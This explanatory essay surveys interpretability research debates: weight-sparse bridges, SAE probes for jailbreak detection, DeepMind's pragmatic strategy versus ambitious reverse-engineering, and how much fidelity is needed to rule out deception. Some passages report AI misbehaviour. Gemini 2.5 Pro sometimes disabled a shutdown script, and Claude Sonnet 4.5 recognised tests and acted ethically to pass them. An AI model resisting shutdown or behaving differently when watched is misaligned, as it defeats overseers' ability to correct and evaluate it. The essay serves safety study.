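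Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models resemble each other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, both sparse models and similarly capable dense models failed to close long nested lists. Sparse and dense models also tended to do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting weights. But these comparisons involve only outputs. Different internal steps could produce the same mistakes, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

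The OpenAI researchers therefore tried to link the two kinds of model with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of simple translators before each attention layer and each neuron layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards good predictions when a calculation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

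In one test, the researchers gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the edit and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon.

These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark at that point and uses it later. They don't show that it computes the signal with two neurons or retrieves it with one attention head. The training also covered only calculations that switch between the models once. A stricter test would switch back and forth at many layers and check whether edits to each step of the sparse circuit had the predicted effects in the dense model. Any translation errors would still count as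 part of the dense model that the sparse circuit doesn't explain.

The researchers suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse model only on examples of one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That might make the method practical for larger models, but the explanation would cover only the kinds of input in those examples.

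## Whether the unexplained remainder matters in practice

A bridged sparse model trained only on examples of deception would leave most of a network unexplained, but some researchers think it could be good enough. They argue that partial fidelity is enough for many uses, so the field shouldn't aim for near-complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this position in 2025, after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

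### DeepMind's test of SAEs

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

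The researchers trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the same activations. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

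Each classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

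Another comparison shows that the residual error mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so the probe couldn't use the information the SAE had lost. Its ranking score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. A drop of 0.048 would take a probe from misranking one pair in 1,000 to misranking about one in 20.

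The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used latents to clean up their data. One latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut. Harmful intent may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do badly.

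Other work reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that SAEs occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

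### Why Nanda doubts that interpretability can guarantee safety

Nanda (2025) used to accept the argument that developers would have to look inside an AI to know whether they could trust it. The reasoning was that a deceptive AI could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he criticised this argument for holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers who look inside a network can also miss things because of superposition and errors in their tools, and proving that a network contains no circuit for deception seems extremely hard.

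He doubted that either approach would lead to highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI, although he was unsure what might happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research. He still thought interpretability was worth having because it can catch things that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of deceptive models escape both, so even a mediocre probe catches most of the deceptive models that the tests miss.

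Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised his view of the most ambitious vision for the field as "probably dead".

### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, based a research strategy on these doubts. The team wrote that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, which it considered unnecessary for making advanced AI go well. It advised researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a safety goal, and to try the simplest methods first.

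The team regretted measuring its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reconstruction error and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error would mean for the intended uses.

Their main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They knew very little about how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hadn't given them a better direction.

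If that direction also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this didn't happen here but says researchers must check for it.

Some of DeepMind's successes didn't require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. Once they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

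The strategy is based on the team's view that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible part. DeepMind is willing to ignore the rest or put a limit on its effects, even if that means never fully understanding a network.

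A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who demand a payoff within ten years will miss such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team partly agrees with the objection. It wants some researchers to follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability.

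### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal opinion. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, which may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

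Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and see whether the model performs worse. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far, so progress means passing gradually stricter tests. As evidence of progress, he compares the 2022 circuit for indirect objects, which has 26 attention heads, with circuits in weight-sparse models, which explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels.

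But those circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to be readable, and Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense, because answering even one question about a network perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure invalidates the answer, which means dealing with all of the network's detail. If the goal is only to be more confident than pragmatic methods allow, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods have a lower ceiling. When developers use a signal to improve a model, they also make the model more likely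 to hide whatever produces the signal, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

In 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* continued the argument by pointing out that pragmatists compare interpretability methods with simpler methods that don't have the same overhead. Researchers then keep the work that scored well, even if nobody learned anything about the network from it. The paper urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving performance. DeepMind's experience with SAEs supports part of this criticism, since the researchers learned something from the latent for question marks even though the probe scored better. But they also learned from the comparison that their SAEs were losing useful information, which reconstruction error alone hadn't shown.

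### A small part that controls the answer

DeepMind can safely ignore the unexplained part only if it contains nothing important for the task. It notes that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in their residual error, so the error isn't just interference.

An Anthropic study from July 2026 shows how misleading the size of a missing part can be. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to one layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

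J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

The division is shorthand for a table of derivatives, one for each pair of numbers. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each token therefore has its own direction in the layer, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

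The J-space held only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors the researchers selected. Intervening on the J-space component changed the model's answer in 59% of trials, while intervening on the remainder changed it in 5%. Per unit of variance, the J-space component had more than 150 times as much effect as the remainder.

This result implies that choosing between SAEs by the variance they explain can favor the wrong one. An SAE that reproduced these concept vectors perfectly except for the J-space component would explain about 93% of the variance but lose most of what determined the answers. Another SAE might explain only 70% of the variance but keep the whole J-space component, and its much larger error would seldom change an answer.

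Activations outside the J-space still matter for other tasks. According to Anthropic, Claude could hold a normal conversation when researchers blocked its J-space, but it lost its more complex reasoning. Grammar and the recall of simple facts don't depend on the J-space, so an error outside it could hurt performance on a grammar test without affecting a reasoning problem.

These figures describe selected concept vectors, not the residual error of any SAE, so they don't show how much of the J-space existing dictionaries miss. When Engels and colleagues restored parts of the SAE error in Gemma, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of each part. But this was an average over ordinary text, which could hide a small component that mattered a lot for a few difficult questions. In its basic form, the Jacobian lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and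 Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the model's workspace only approximately.

SAEs can also miss most features while explaining most of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on artificial data, where the true features were known. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### How much fidelity different uses need

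Researchers looking for a hypothesis need the least fidelity, because they can check each idea separately. The question-mark latent was useful even if it didn't perfectly describe anything in Gemma, because the researchers could look at their datasets and see that only one contained questions. In the Anthropic study, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. Words like these are a reason to inspect the code. An unfaithful tool will miss real leads and produce false ones, but following a false lead only wastes time.

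Detecting a known property requires more, because the tool has to be right repeatedly without anyone checking each case. But it only has to be right about that property. DeepMind's linear probe measures only one direction in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activations. Users can measure how often it fails on labelled examples, and they don't need to know why. The main danger is that real prompts will differ from the examples. The probe did well on unfamiliar prompts, but the classifiers built from about 20 latents did worse on them than on familiar ones.

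To edit a behaviour, researchers need to know what the edit changes. They can measure much of this by running the edited network, because the unexplained parts still affect the result. If other components compensate for the edit, for example, researchers will see the behaviour persist. But these tests can't rule out bad effects on inputs that nobody tried. Shi and colleagues conclude that features recovered by current methods already support useful detection and intervention in particular settings, despite the methods' known faults.

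That would be a case of ruling a behaviour out, which is far more demanding. Suppose a network does something dangerous whenever an internal score exceeds 5. Researchers can explain part of the score, e, but not the remainder, r:

score = e + r

One input where the total exceeds 5 is enough to show that the behaviour can happen, and running the network on that input confirms it. Proving that it never happens requires knowing that the total stays at or below 5 for every input. If e never exceeds 2, the network is safe as long as r never exceeds 3. Even perfect knowledge of e isn't enough without some limit on r.

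A small average remainder doesn't provide that limit. If the size of r averages 0.01 over a million inputs, it could still exceed 3 on about 3,300 of them. The limit also has to cover everything outside the explanation that could affect the score, because one overlooked component could push the score above 5. The commenter raised the same difficulty about hidden structure.

Researchers can bound the unexplained remainder without explaining it, so DeepMind's idea of bounding the messy heuristics could work in principle. Compact proofs do this for tiny networks, but structureless noise made some of their worst-case bounds too large to be useful.

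Testing can provide a weaker guarantee without any explanation of the network. If a network behaves well on three million randomly chosen prompts, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in a million prompts of that kind. This reasoning fails if the model can detect that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 often could, or if an attacker chooses the prompts. People most want to rule out a behaviour by examining the network's internals in these situations.

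### Whether anyone has set a threshold

Nobody in this debate has proposed and defended a figure for how much fidelity is enough. Nanda asked whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception, but he didn't answer. He did suggest that a "highly reliable" safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. That standard applies to the safeguard as a whole, and he didn't say how faithful an explanation would have to be to meet it.

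A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deceptive circuit. This would remove the remainder instead of limiting its effects, so nobody would need to know what was in it.

However, the unexplained remainder could matter a lot. Even an SAE that recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss cancelled the benefit of most of the model's training compute. Another commenter said that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. A third doubted that even the part counted as understood would be safe, because an SAE's latents may not mean quite what people think and the exact strength of their activations could carry hidden information. Many heuristics that each make sense could also combine in unexpected ways.

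Anyone setting a threshold would also have to specify what the percentage measures. For example, an explanation that left out the whole J-space component of Anthropic's concept vectors would still meet a requirement to cover 90% of the variance.
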